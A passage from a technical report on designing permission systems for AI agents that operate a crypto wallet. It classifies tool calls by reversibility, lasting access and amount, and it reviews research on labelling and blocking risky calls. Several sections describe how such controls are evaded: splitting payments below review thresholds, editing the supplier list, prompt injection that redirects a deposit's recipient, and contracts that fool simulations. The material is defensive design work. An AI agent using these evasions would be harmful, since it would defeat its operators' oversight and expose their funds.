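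They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but should not let the rating determine them. That is sensible advice for a committee but less useful for a permission system, where the rating usually determines the decision because no one is there to interpret it.

Other researchers have tried to repair the matrix. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology compare two example forecasts. The first gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. The second gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of the other two. If a warning requires at least a 10% chance in one category, only the second forecast triggers it, though the first is clearly more alarming.

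They solve this by making the categories overlap, so that "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme rain. The first forecast then gives a 27% chance of rain in that category, so it triggers a warning too. The warning level in their system can never fall when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe. This corrects the ordering but leaves some range compression, since any rainfall above 200 millimetres still counts as extreme.

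Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) note in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that most published criticism of risk matrices concerns the mathematics of those with numerical scales, and that few researchers had tested how people use matrices. In their two experiments with 2,699 participants, a matrix was not always better than a short text. When each band stood for a likelihood five times that of the band below, people understood the matrix better if the bands were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 rather than 1 to 5.

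The replies to Cox are stronger on ordering than on his objection that a rating can't determine where to spend money. The token approvals illustrate that objection. When reviewers became less reliable, the best decision for A3 changed from review to block, but a rating based on its likelihood and severity would have stayed the same because neither had changed.

### When a broad category is good enough

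A broad category is good enough when its calls could cause similar losses and are about equally burdensome to review or block. An agent that only reads pages from a company's public handbook needs only one rule for reading files, because none of those pages needs protecting from it. The same rule would work poorly for a folder that also holds salary records.

A single rule can also do little harm when losses differ widely, as long as the same decision is best for all of them. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts agent actions into seven classes, one of which includes refunds of both 5,000 and 50,000 dollars. The class determines only the fallback, which is to draft the refund for a person to approve. The system still sets aside a different reserve for each refund, and the agent can issue a refund without approval only if that refund's reserve fits within the remaining budget. The broad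 class does little harm because the amount still affects the decision.

In the remaining case, finer labels would help but nobody can assign them reliably. People may be no better at this than software. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's methods, cites Ball and Watt's finding that different people using risk matrices reach vastly different evaluations. In the worked example with perfect reviewers, a company whose labels miss 5% of the dangerous approvals should review all 100 approvals and accept the extra 436.50 a month until its labels improve.

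## Dividing actions into classes by their consequences

Before a company can write separate rules, it has to decide which calls to group together. Action classes group calls by what they change and how much harm they could do, whereas capability categories group them by the function they run. A payment to a supplier belongs in the same action class whether the agent sends it as a token transfer or through a custom payment contract.

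### How to build the classes

The procedure has six steps:

1. List the operations the agent can run, and split any operation whose arguments can change its effect.
2. Record the same attributes for each one, such as whether anyone can undo it and how much money it puts at risk.
3. Choose the attributes that decide the class and the order in which to test them.
4. Set thresholds for attributes that vary by degree, mainly the amount.
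5. Write tie-breaks for calls that fit two classes or whose attributes are uncertain.
6. Add a class for calls that fit nowhere else.

Dividing actions by their consequences requires a more detailed list than the tool names provide. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which studies when a small language model should hand a step to a larger one, rates the risk of each call rather than each tool, because a filtered delete and an unfiltered one can use the same tool. In a wallet, `approve` needs at least three entries: a limited allowance, an unlimited allowance, and an amount of zero, which cancels an allowance and makes the wallet safer.

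The permission system also has to be able to enforce each entry. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines 15 permissions for agents at a company called TechCorp. It rejects an `internal_search` permission because no single credential could grant it. It separates reading from writing only where their security risks differ. Reading mainly risks a leak, while writing can leave lasting changes or let an attacker impersonate someone.

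Seven yes-or-no attributes would allow up to 128 classes, most of them useless. An attribute that never changes a decision can be recorded without being used to divide actions into classes.

A threshold belongs at the amount where the best decision changes. Suppose, as before, that a review costs 5 dollars and catches every bad call. Suppose also that one in 1,000 payments to known suppliers is wrong or fraudulent, and one in 50 payments to new addresses. If a bad payment loses the full amount, a review is worth its cost above this point:

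`threshold = cost of a review / chance of loss`

That gives 5,000 dollars for known suppliers and 250 dollars for new addresses. The probabilities used are guesses, but the gap between the two amounts is a good reason not to use one limit for all payments.

Ties should go to the more dangerous class, since missing an A3 call does far more harm than an unnecessary review. A call with two effects should therefore take whichever class comes first in the order, and an attribute that nobody can establish should take its worse value.

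The class for unknown calls covers any call that is missing from the company's list of operations. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system that checks tool calls before they run, has ten named types of action and an eleventh called UNKNOWN. *RATION* (2026) uses a language model to sort requests into types of task and adds a fallback category for those that match none. Unknown calls should be blocked by default or go to human review. If many calls fall into this class, the company needs to revisit its list.

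### What to record about each call

| Attribute | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Who can undo the effect, for how long and at what cost | The owner can cancel an unused allowance but cannot recall a transfer |
| Reach beyond the user | Whether the effect reaches people or systems outside the company | Sending an email, but not saving a draft |
| Lasting access | Whether the call lets someone else act later, and when that power ends | An allowance or a shared folder |
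| Amount at stake | The most the company could lose, now or later | 500 USDC for A1, the whole balance for A2 |
| Data sensitivity | What the call reads or reveals | A public handbook or a salary file |
| Trust in the target | How the company knows the recipient or contract | A verified exchange or an unknown address |
| Change of control | Whether the call changes who gives orders or sets limits | C3, or adding an administrator to a cloud account |

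Reversibility is hard to record because it depends on the surroundings as well as the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) defines it as a declared recovery contract, in which the organisation running the agent states how it would undo a call. The organisation has to supply the backups and recovery commands itself. The paper sorts calls into five classes, R0 to R4. By default, its software asks before running a call in R2, R3 or R4 and leaves existing rules in force for R0 and R1. The paper does not treat reversibility as a replacement for severity, authorization or field-specific limits.

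That caution applies to token approvals. If a record showed only how reversible each action is, A3 would look safer than T1, the 40-dollar payment to a supplier, because the company can cancel A3's allowance until someone spends it.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) suggests assessing reach and trust by judging an action together with the boundary it crosses. Its list of facts to record includes the destination's type, visibility and owner, the account the agent is using, and whether the data is sensitive. Uploading a file to the company's own storage is then a different case from uploading it to a public link, even if the agent uses the same tool for both.

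Evidence of trust should come from a record that the agent cannot edit. In the Badger theft, the attackers had altered the website that named the spender.

Data sensitivity matters little in classifying the nine wallet calls, since anyone can see balances and transfers on a public blockchain. It often determines the class of actions involving email and files.

### Yes-or-no tests in a fixed order

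Chen's seven classes for insuring agent actions come closest to this procedure. The system records whether a call commits or transfers money and how much, whether it binds an outside party, and whether it adds to stored data or overwrites it. If it overwrites data, the system also records whether anyone can restore the old version. It takes these facts from the tool's specification, not from the model's description of what it is doing. It then runs the tests below in order and stops at the first match.

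| Class | Test | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Binds a party the system does not control | Pause and pass the request to a person |
| Monetary, high | Involves money above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Monetary, low | Involves money up to the cap | Run it |
| Destructive | Overwrites or removes data for good | Record the proposal without running it |
| Modifying write | Overwrites data that someone can restore | Work out the changes without applying them |
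| Additive write | Only adds data | Run it |
| Read-only | Changes nothing | Run it |

The safe default applies when the remaining budget cannot cover a call's reserve. Three of the classes need no reserve, so their calls run.

The monetary cap is fixed for each field of work, and the operator has to declare it. It does not rise with the agent's budget, because large refunds would then be classed as low-risk whenever the budget was generous. Chen left tests of different caps to future work, so the paper has no evidence on where to set one.

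Any call that fails the first six tests counts as read-only, which would be dangerous for an unfamiliar call. Chen guards against this with a safeguard separate from the classes. When the software cannot turn a request into one clear action, it finds up to five plausible actions close to the request and charges the largest reserve any of them would need. If it finds none, it records a failure.

The scheme has no test for lasting access, so it classifies some wallet actions coarsely. Setting an allowance overwrites a number in the token contract, and the owner can change that number back. If an allowance does not count as committing money, A1, A2 and A3 are all modifying writes, in the same class as updating a customer's address. If it does count, a cap of 1,000 dollars would separate A1 from the other two. The definition allows either reading, so two companies could both follow it and classify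 A3 differently.

The scheme handles C3 better. Giving away the wallet is destructive if it does not count as a payment or an outside commitment, because the company cannot restore the old owner. The safe default is then to record the proposal without running it. This is sensible, even though the scheme has no test for control.

Every read falls into one class, whether the agent opens a handbook or a salary file. Chen tracks reads under a separate budget and leaves measuring the harm from lost privacy to future work.

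### Ranking by reversibility

Banks have their own reasons to want a common list of actions, since regulators need to compare agents across institutions. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, propose twelve classes ordered by reversibility and consequence. The lower six cover work inside the institution: reading, analysing, drafting, recommending, writing notes and committing work such as closing a case. The upper six are:

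- external communication, which is hard to reverse
- bounded transactions, such as a trade that the institution can still cancel
- moving funds
- regulatory filings
- changes to access and infrastructure
- creating other agents or giving them credentials

The top of this list doesn't really follow reversibility. Changes to access rank above moving funds, even though an administrator can usually withdraw a permission more easily than a bank can recall a wire. The draft calls access changes "irreversible and risk-amplifying", and "risk-amplifying" is the better reason for the ranking, because someone who gains access can go on to do many other things. C3 is worse than T3 for the same reason.

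For each agent, the institution lists which classes it permits and which it prohibits. Auditors can check this list against the agent's real permissions, but the list doesn't include amounts. T1 and T3 both move funds, so permitting one permits the other unless the institution adds a transaction cap, which the draft treats as a separate control. The classes also don't account for data sensitivity, although Hsu and colleagues note that it can considerably raise the risk of a read-only agent.

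Xu and colleagues use a number in place of a ranked list. Each type of action has an irreversibility weight between 0 and 1:

| Type of action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Writing to a file with saved versions | 0.10 |
| Writing to a file without saved versions | 0.60 |
| Deleting with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Sending an email or external message | 0.80 |
| Committed financial transaction | 0.90 |
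| Permanent deletion | 1.00 |

The weight multiplies a combined score for the action's other features: how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it occurs in the task, and how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent in the logs. An action that changes nothing therefore scores zero regardless of its other features. In one example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then updates a production database. Eight of its ten actions are reads, tests or checks and score 0. The edit to the program scores 0.081, and the database update, with a weight of 0.90, scores 0.621. A system that monitored these scores could request review only for the database update, which is the only step that needs it.

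The weights do not distinguish between payments. T1 and T3 both get 0.90, because the method uses the amount only later, to estimate the size of the loss from the customer's assets. That is reasonable for setting an insurance premium, but a permission rule based on the weight alone would treat the two payments the same.

The table of weights also has no row for granting access. A token approval might count as a committed financial transaction, weighted 0.90, or as a call that has the same result however often the agent repeats it, weighted only 0.25. Xu and colleagues tell organisations to change the defaults where backups, transaction logs or approval workflows alter what they can reverse, so a wallet operator would need to add its own row.

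They also report that irreversibility matters more than any other feature in their score. Without it, the rank correlation between estimated and true failure probability fell from 0.948 to 0.751. This is weak evidence about real agents because the data were simulated. The formula also multiplies everything else by irreversibility, so removing it was always likely to lower the correlation the most.

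### Grouping by kind of operation

*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) groups actions by the kind of work they do, using nine classes that include deployment, database changes, identity and authority, and payments. Wang works for Ond Holdings, and the paper describes a commercial product built on the scheme.

The payment class groups charges, refunds, invoices and transfers. A charge brings money in, a refund sends it out, and an invoice is only a request for payment. A separate blockchain class covers signing, sending, swapping and moving assets between blockchains. All nine wallet calls could fall into that class, which makes it broader than the three capability categories it would replace.

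Such classes are more useful for deciding what to check than for setting limits. Wang attaches a requirement to each, such as knowing the destination and the sending account before data leaves the company. The system also records an action's target and reversibility separately, so a policy can use them. However, its standard record has no field for the amount, which any rule separating T1 from T3 needs.

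### Which attribute should come first

A wire transfer to a vendor is both a payment and a commitment to an outside party. Chen classes it as an external commitment, because a system can estimate the cost of losing money but cannot cancel an obligation to someone else, however much it spends. This puts a 50,000-dollar wire in the same class as an email to a customer. Hsu and colleagues would put the wire with other movements of funds, which they rank above external messages.

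The choice matters little for a large wire, because both of Chen's possible classes require a reserve and send the request to a person when the budget runs short. It matters much more for a small payment. If paying a supplier counts as an outside commitment, T1 needs a reserve and may have to wait for a person. If the amount were tested first, T1 would fall under the cap and simply run. Nearly every payment from a company's wallet goes to an outside party, so if outside commitments were tested first, the cap would apply to almost no payments.

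Chen's order makes more sense for an agent that also writes to vendors. A 40-dollar payment might come with a message accepting a three-year contract that could cost far more. The order should therefore depend on whether the commitment can cost more than the money sent. It cannot in a plain USDC transfer, because the token contract records only a change in balances.

A company can add an action's attributes into one score instead of choosing an order for them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives each action an impact score, which is a weighted sum of its irreversibility, the extent of its effects and the sensitivity of its data. An action that scores above a threshold needs an approval that covers only that exact call.

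In a weighted sum, a low score can offset a high one. Suppose the three weights are equal and C3 scores 1 for irreversibility, 1 for extent and 0 for data sensitivity. Its total is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 the agent could give away control of the wallet without asking anyone. Checking the criteria in a fixed order avoids this, as long as change of control comes first. However, this method ignores whatever comes after the first match, so each class still needs its own thresholds.

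### Sorting the nine calls

For the wallet, these tests work in the following order:

1. **Change of control.** Does the call change who controls the wallet, its code or its limits?
2. **Lasting access.** Does it let someone outside the company take assets later?
3. **Value sent out.** Does anything leave the company without a guaranteed return in the same transaction?
4. **Bounded exchange.** Does it trade one asset for another with an enforced minimum return?
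5. **Internal move.** Does everything it affects stay under the company's control?

A call that passes none of these tests belongs in the unknown class. So does a call that the software cannot read, even if the call seems to pass one of the tests.

The calls are ordered by how much power they give another party. A new owner gets the most, the holder of an allowance gets less, and the recipient of a transfer gets none.

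The table places the nine calls and adds five others for comparison.

| Class | Transfers | Token approvals | Other contract calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of control | The Bybit substitute, going by its function name | None | C3 |
| Lasting access | None | A1, A2, A3 | Submitting a signed permit that sets an allowance |
| Value sent out | T1, T2, T3 | None | Paying a supplier through a payment contract |
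| Bounded exchange | None | None | C2 |
| Internal move | Sending tokens to another wallet the company owns | Approving 0, which cancels an allowance | C1 |

The classes cut across all three categories, although the nine calls alone don't show this. Among those nine, only contract calls seem to need splitting, because the three transfers share a class and so do the three token approvals. Among the other five, a transfer between the company's own wallets has more in common with C1 than with T3, and cancelling an allowance uses the same function as A3 but has the opposite effect. A rule that sent every token approval to human review would therefore delay cancellations, the calls that a company under attack most needs to make quickly.

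Thresholds then divide the larger classes. Lasting access needs separate rules for limited allowances to verified contracts (A1), unlimited allowances to verified contracts (A2), and any allowance to an unknown contract (A3). For value sent out, the thresholds calculated earlier would allow T1 and T2 and send T3 to review.

A swap should count as a bounded exchange (C2) only if the company already accepts the token it will receive and takes the price from an independent source. Otherwise, the swap should count as value sent out. Without these conditions, an attacker could create a worthless token and control its quoted price, so that a swap of 1,000 USDC for it would satisfy a 1% limit and still lose the full amount.

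Severity needs a separate scale, such as one from L0 to L6, because the tests are not ordered by size of loss. A1 comes before T3, although A1 exposes 500 USDC and T3 loses 90,000. Reviewers also need a plain name for each class, such as "lets someone else spend your money".

### Calls that are worse together

An agent can do serious damage through a series of calls that each look acceptable, most simply by repeating a small one. If payments to new addresses need review above 250 dollars, an agent can send the 90,000 USDC of T3 as 360 payments of 250 without triggering a review. Similarly, allowances of 500 USDC to each of 200 contracts would expose the whole wallet, even though each allowance looks like A1.

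The remedy is to apply limits to totals. Chen requires the system to treat a refund split into five smaller ones as the same exposure and count them all against one budget. *RATION* also counts calls, and its sample policy allows an agent to send two emails per task. A call count is a crude limit for payments, so the company also needs a running total in dollars.

Repeated actions are easier to catch than a combination of different ones. Suppose an agent adds an attacker's address to the company's list of known suppliers and then sends 4,000 USDC to that address. The edit moves no money, and the payment is below the threshold for known suppliers. The best defence is to treat any edit to the list as a change of control, because it alters the limits on later payments.

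Tests of agents suggest that such combinations are common. *SABER* (2026) tests programming agents in project folders where earlier actions affect later ones. Harm from a sequence of individually plausible actions occurred at an average rate of 21.0%, with individual models ranging from 5.7% to 37.6%. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tests skills, which are add-on abilities that an agent can load. Attacks almost never succeeded when the agent had a single skill, but they succeeded about a third of the time when one skill could find a target and another could act on it. Neither experiment involved a wallet, so the rates do not apply directly to agents that use one.

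A system can also prohibit combinations outright. Muruaga's design keeps a record of the types of action an agent has already taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited pair, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. He proves that no series of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if three conditions hold:

- Every forbidden outcome requires some particular pair of action types, and the list includes at least one such pair for each outcome.
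- The system checks actions one at a time.
- The list does not change during the session.

The proof is that the first action of a pair is already in the record when the agent requests the second, so the system refuses the second.

The theorem's guarantee depends on how complete the list is, as Muruaga's tests on 1,054 recorded attack cases show. With a complete list, none of the 544 attempted data thefts succeeded. After he removed one pair, 39.9% did. In the other 510 cases, one harmful call was enough, and 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list, so prohibiting pairs cannot replace limits on individual calls.

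Some attacks avoid every prohibited pair. An agent might read a confidential file, copy it into another document and send that document to a colleague's account that the attacker controls. Muruaga handles such cases with ordered sequences of three or more action types. The lists for each field he tested contain three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences.

Coarse classes weaken this defence too. In a second set of 400 attack tools, 60 got through because two kinds of data export were labelled as ordinary writes. With the correct label, an existing pair would have blocked them. In a third test, Muruaga inserted an attacker's call into 609 agent runs, and 18 attacks succeeded. In 14 of these, the attack belonged to the same class as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event, so the system could not tell them apart.

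Prohibiting combinations of actions also blocks legitimate work. An agent that reads an invoice and emails the supplier about it performs the same two types of action as an agent that steals data by email. With all of Muruaga's checks on, the task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated reviewer could approve high-impact actions. A rule that is also based on the recipient and the sensitivity of the data should cause fewer needless blocks, but it requires more information about each call.

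A combination of actions can be safer than one of them alone. Before C2, the agent has to approve 1,000 USDC for the exchange, which on its own creates lasting access. Many smart accounts can run the approval and the swap as one transaction, so either both take effect or neither does. If the swap uses the whole allowance, the exchange has nothing left to spend later, and the system can classify the pair as a bounded exchange.

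Several agents can also share responsibility for a sequence of actions. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so together they can do something none could do alone. They recommend recording the combined action as its own class and testing the whole system.

An attacker can also spread the steps over time. Muruaga's record resets with each session, and he acknowledges that an attack split between two sessions gets through. A wallet's record should cover the account across sessions, because an allowance granted in one session is still there in the next.

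## Assigning each call to its class

Action classes help only if the permission system can tell which class a call belongs to. Before a call runs, software can examine the tool's name, description and input schema, the call's arguments, and the result of a simulation, which runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain. Most of the differences between the nine wallet calls appear only in the arguments and the simulated result, which are specific to each call, while the name, description and schema are the same every time an agent uses the tool.

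### Why the label belongs to the call

Suppose the agent has one wallet tool, `send_transaction`, which takes an address, an amount of ether and a block of encoded data. All nine example calls can go through it. If the company labels the tool by its worst use, every supplier payment is classed as giving away the wallet, but if it goes by the usual use, C3 is classed as a payment.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* avoids this by giving a risk tier to each call, meaning the tool together with its arguments:

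| Tier | Kind of call | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Only reads | Searching a calendar |
| R1 | Makes a small change that the user can reverse | Saving an email draft, adding a private event |
| R2 | Is visible to outsiders, or affects money or privacy | Emailing an outsider, moving a meeting and notifying the guests |
| R3 | Destroys something or is hard to reverse | Deleting a file permanently, deleting emails in bulk |

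A narrow read is R0, but a call to the same tool can be R2 or R3 if its arguments make it a bulk export. The paper fixed the boundaries between tiers before its tests, using deterministic rules.

The case for labelling calls rests more on examples like these than on measured benefits. Removing the risk information from the paper's method for handing steps to a larger model, while keeping the number of handovers the same, left the share of tasks completed at 82.7%. The share of steps that were both wrong and risky rose from 3.8% to 5.8%, a difference of one step in 52. The tiers also don't account for the amount, so a wallet would still need its own thresholds to separate T1 from T3.

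### What names can show

A function's name is the easiest evidence to get and the easiest to fake. A contract's developer chooses its function names, and the code doesn't have to match them. The Bybit attackers exploited this by naming their function `transfer`.

Hu, He and Wang (2025), in *WalletProbe*, tested how 39 popular browser extensions handle misleading names. Of these, 34 were wallets and five were tools that check transactions for a wallet. One test used 17 function names known from scams, such as `claimRewards`. In that test, 24 extensions flagged every name, and the other 15 flagged none and only displayed the name to the user. The researchers also found 7,049 contracts that had functions with these names and took money without giving any back. Victims lost more than $15.5 million to them.

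A list of bad function names is a weak defence because a scammer can pick a new one. The company should therefore ignore a familiar name on an unfamiliar contract. The name is useful on a contract the company has already checked, because the company knows what code it refers to.

### What descriptions and schemas can show

A description and a schema give a labeller more to work with. The best evidence on how much more comes from Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, who built a program that runs between an agent and a Model Context Protocol server. When the server lists its tools, the program passes each tool's name, description and schema to a language model, which returns three kinds of label:

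- **Action type:** what the tool can do, from ten options that include reading, deleting, sending and spending. A tool can have several.
- **Data sensitivity:** whether the tool handles health, financial, location or other private data.
- **Externality:** whether the tool affects other people, money or the physical world.

The program classifies the type of action separately from the sensitivity of the data, so it can treat reading a bank record as a harmless action on sensitive data. Users then write plain-language rules about spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. If several rules apply to a tool, the program follows the strictest.

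To test the labels, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and chose 120 of them, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled all 120 independently. Their agreement was 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for the other two kinds of label, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That agreement is high, but the labellers saw only each tool's name, description and schema. They did not run the tools or read their code, so a misleading description could have led all three to the same wrong label.

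Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. It matched the complete set of action labels for 69.0% of them and the main action for 90.0%. Yan also compared it with three simpler methods on all 120 tools:

| Method | Full set of action labels correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
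| Broad read, write or admin scope, as in OAuth | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels copied from the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The language model's score on the full set is slightly inflated because these 120 tools include the 20 that Yan used to refine its instructions. Keywords do fairly well on the main action, so a short list of verbs is a reasonable start for a company that only wants to know whether a tool mainly reads or deletes. Such a list is much worse at finding the tool's other actions.

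The OAuth-style method finds the main action about three times in four, probably because a broad scope such as "write" expands into so many action labels that the right one is usually among them. The scope also adds wrong labels, so the method gets the full set right for only one tool in six. Copying labels from similar text gets the main action wrong more than half the time. Some of these errors may occur because tools that create and delete the same kind of record can have almost identical descriptions.

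### Labelling errors and low confidence

Yan also had the language model label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones, ten times each, to check whether its answers were consistent. The clear tools received the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones changed action label between runs. A company that stores the first answer hides this inconsistency, but the stored label may still be wrong.

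Yan then simulated a rule that blocked each type of action in turn. When it relied on the labels, the rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. In the earlier example with 100 token approvals, separate rules stopped being worthwhile at an error rate between 1.4% and 14%, depending on the assumptions. Yan's 14% is at the top of that range, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because Yan counted tools rather than calls and picked hard ones. Still, the result gives little reason to rely on descriptions alone.

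Sending doubtful cases to human review helped only slightly. The language model attached a confidence score to each label, and the program asked the user about any tool that scored below 0.6. This reduced the share of dangerous tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that triggered a needless prompt or block from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because only 3 of the 120 tools scored below 0.6, and the model had labeled most of the dangerous tools it got wrong with high confidence.

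These tests used ordinary tools whose developers presumably meant to describe them accurately. A hostile developer could write a false description or hide instructions in it for the model that assigns the labels, but Yan did not test these attacks. Yan concludes that the labelling program is "not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own". A server can also attach optional hints to a tool, such as a mark for destructive actions. *Do I Need the Cloud?* similarly recommends combining these hints with a local list of permitted tools, since the hints may not be trustworthy.

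Even an accurate description has a more basic limit, because it covers everything a tool can do. A correct label for `send_transaction`, "can spend money, grant access and change ownership", applies equally to T1 and C3.

### What the arguments can show

The arguments distinguish most of the nine calls. T1 and T3 differ in recipient and amount, A1 and A2 differ only in amount, and A2 and A3 differ only in spender. But software has to work out what effect the arguments have, and many wallets do not.

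Many collectible tokens have a function called `setApprovalForAll`, which lets another address move every item the owner holds in a collection. Hu and colleagues found that 20 of the 39 extensions warned users about this function but not about `approve` with the largest possible amount, which has much the same effect on an ordinary token. These extensions missed the difference between A1 and A2 because their warnings depended on the function's name and ignored the amount.

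When other ways to avoid the warning are counted, 29 extensions had some weakness in how they handled token approvals. In 14 of them, removing the `0x` that normally comes before encoded data made the warning disappear. The network's computers restore the missing characters, so the approval still takes effect.

The researchers counted 1,146,213 `approve` transactions that granted unlimited access on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025. The missing warning could have mattered in any of them, but the figure is not a count of thefts, and many of the spenders were probably legitimate exchanges.

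Evidence on how much arguments add in general is less clear. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that adds up risk scores for the user's instruction, the tool and the call. It scores each tool once and stores the result, but scores the argument values on every call. Using GPT-4o, it recognised 80.7% of risky requests that involved a single app. Removing the call score lowered this to 65.7%, a smaller drop than from removing the instruction score (to 62.8%) or the tool score (to 61.7%).

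Xia and colleagues report that risky argument values were relatively rare in their test set. All 1,200 test requests were risky, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't measure needless blocks. The largest share of the remaining errors (47%) came from judging the call together with the instruction. In one case, GPT-4o did not flag setting an air conditioner to 0 degrees overnight.

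Wallet software can check whether an address is on the supplier list, or whether 90,000 is more than 250, without common sense. When a call's class depends on an exact value, ordinary code should check that value. A language model should at most help with the parts that can only be decided by interpreting text.

### What a simulation can show

Simulation is most useful for custom functions, whose arguments may reveal little about what they do. It can show that a call named `claimRewards` takes money out of the wallet. But it has to report allowances and ownership as well as balances, because a simulation limited to balances shows nothing for the token approvals or C3.

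An attacker can also write a contract that behaves differently in a simulation. Hu and colleagues explain that the wallets MetaMask and Rabby set the fee price to zero when they simulated Ethereum transactions. A malicious contract could check that price, pay the user when it was zero, and take the user's assets otherwise. Both wallets have since stopped showing results for transactions that depend on such values. Because a contract can behave this way, a call should move to a more dangerous class if simulation reveals an extra effect, but a clean simulation should never move it to a safer one.

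### Labels that depend on the task

So far, the label has depended on what a call does, not on whether the user wanted it. T2, which sends 40 dollars to a new address, gets the same class whether the request came from the company's accountant or from a prompt injection in an email.

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, built TS-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise the unwanted calls before they run. For each step, the model sees the user's request, the steps so far, the available tools and the proposed call. It then rates the call as safe, controversial or unsafe. The test set has 7,188 steps from three existing collections of agent runs, and the correct labels follow different rules in each:

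- **AgentHarm**, where users ask for harmful things. Calls to explicitly harmful tools are unsafe, and other calls in the same task are controversial because they may help with it.
- **ASB**, where a prompt injection describes a task that leads the agent to pick an attack tool. The call is unsafe if the tool is aggressive and controversial if it is not.
- **AgentDojo**, where a prompt injection misuses ordinary tools such as `send_email`. The call is unsafe if it serves the attacker and changes something.

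AgentDojo most resembles the wallet case, because the danger of a call depends on its arguments. In ASB, about half of the attack tools have names or descriptions that reveal they are harmful, such as `DestructiveMaintenance`, which a real attacker would probably avoid. However, Mou and colleagues excluded AgentDojo calls that served the attacker without changing anything, so it does not test whether a model can recognize a read call that prepares for a theft.

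TS-Guard, a model trained for this task, labelled 84.8% of steps correctly on AgentHarm, 95.0% on ASB and 91.7% on AgentDojo when controversial steps were counted as unsafe. The best of the other models reached 81.5%, 65.8% and 79.7%. TS-Guard's large lead on ASB is partly due to its training on other parts of the same collection.

The choice that matters for a permission system is how to treat calls with the middle rating, and accuracy doesn't show that choice. The AgentDojo counts below follow from the paper's reported accuracy and recall (the share of unsafe calls that a model catches).

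| Model | Ratings that stop a call | Missed blocks (of 352 unsafe calls) | Needless blocks (of 868 safe calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | Controversial and unsafe | 37 | 64 |
| TS-Guard | Unsafe only | 166 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | Controversial and unsafe | 0 | 540 |
| GPT-4o | Unsafe only | 3 | 181 |

TS-Guard gave its middle rating, "controversial", to 186 calls, and 129 of them were attacks. A system that lets controversial calls run would miss almost half of the attacks. Unlike in Yan's test, these calls contain most of the mistakes, so sending them to human review is worthwhile.

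The table also shows that a less accurate model can be the better choice. Stopping only the calls that GPT-4o rates unsafe catches 34 more attacks than the strict version of TS-Guard, but it also needlessly blocks 117 more calls. If each needless block leads to a 5-dollar review, the extra reviews cost 585 dollars. That is worth paying if the average missed attack costs more than about 17 dollars, as most attacks on a wallet would. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably give different figures, but the same calculation applies.

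A permission system should store this rating separately from the action class. A call that looks safe because it fits the user's request can still exceed a limit, and the system should not let a model's interpretation of the request reclassify a C3 call as a payment.

### A procedure for the nine calls

For a wallet, the company can assign most labels with ordinary code:

1. Take the exact transaction that the wallet will sign, and convert it to a standard format. A website's description of the transaction doesn't count as evidence.
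2. Check how the transaction runs. Treat a delegatecall as a change of control unless it runs code that the company has already checked.
3. Look up the target address in the company's list of contracts. If it is missing, put the call in the unknown class, whatever the function's name.
4. Decode the function and its arguments with the definitions stored for that contract. Encode the result again and confirm that it matches the original data.
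5. Compare the arguments with records that the agent cannot edit, such as the supplier list, and run the tests for each class in order, starting with change of control.
6. Simulate the transaction. If it has an effect that the label does not cover, use the more dangerous label.

Signed messages go through the same steps, because a permit can create an allowance without a transaction from the wallet. The table shows what determines the class of each example call.

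| Call | Deciding evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Recipient is on the supplier list, and 40 is below 5,000 | Value sent out, known recipient, small |
| T2 | Recipient is not on the list, and 40 is below 250 | Value sent out, new recipient, small |
| T3 | Recipient is not on the list, and 90,000 is above 250 | Value sent out, new recipient, large |
| A1 | Spender is verified, and 500 is within the company's cap | Lasting access, limited |
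| A2 | Spender is verified, and the amount is above the cap | Lasting access, unlimited |
| A3 | Spender is not on the list | Lasting access, unknown spender |
| C1 | Target is the company's vault, and the deposit is credited to the wallet | Internal move |
| C2 | Target is a verified exchange, the wallet receives the new tokens, and the minimum return is within 1% of an independent price | Bounded exchange |
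| C3 | Target is the wallet itself, and the function changes its owner | Change of control |

For A2, the code should compare the amount with a cap, such as the most the company would ever trade at once. Checking only for the largest possible number would miss an amount one smaller, which is just as dangerous.

The classes of C1 and C2 depend on an easily overlooked argument, the address that receives the result. Many deposit and swap functions let the caller choose this address. If a prompt injection changed it in C1, the right amount would still go into the right vault through the right function, but the money would belong to the attacker, so the call would count as value sent out.

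### When software cannot decode the arguments

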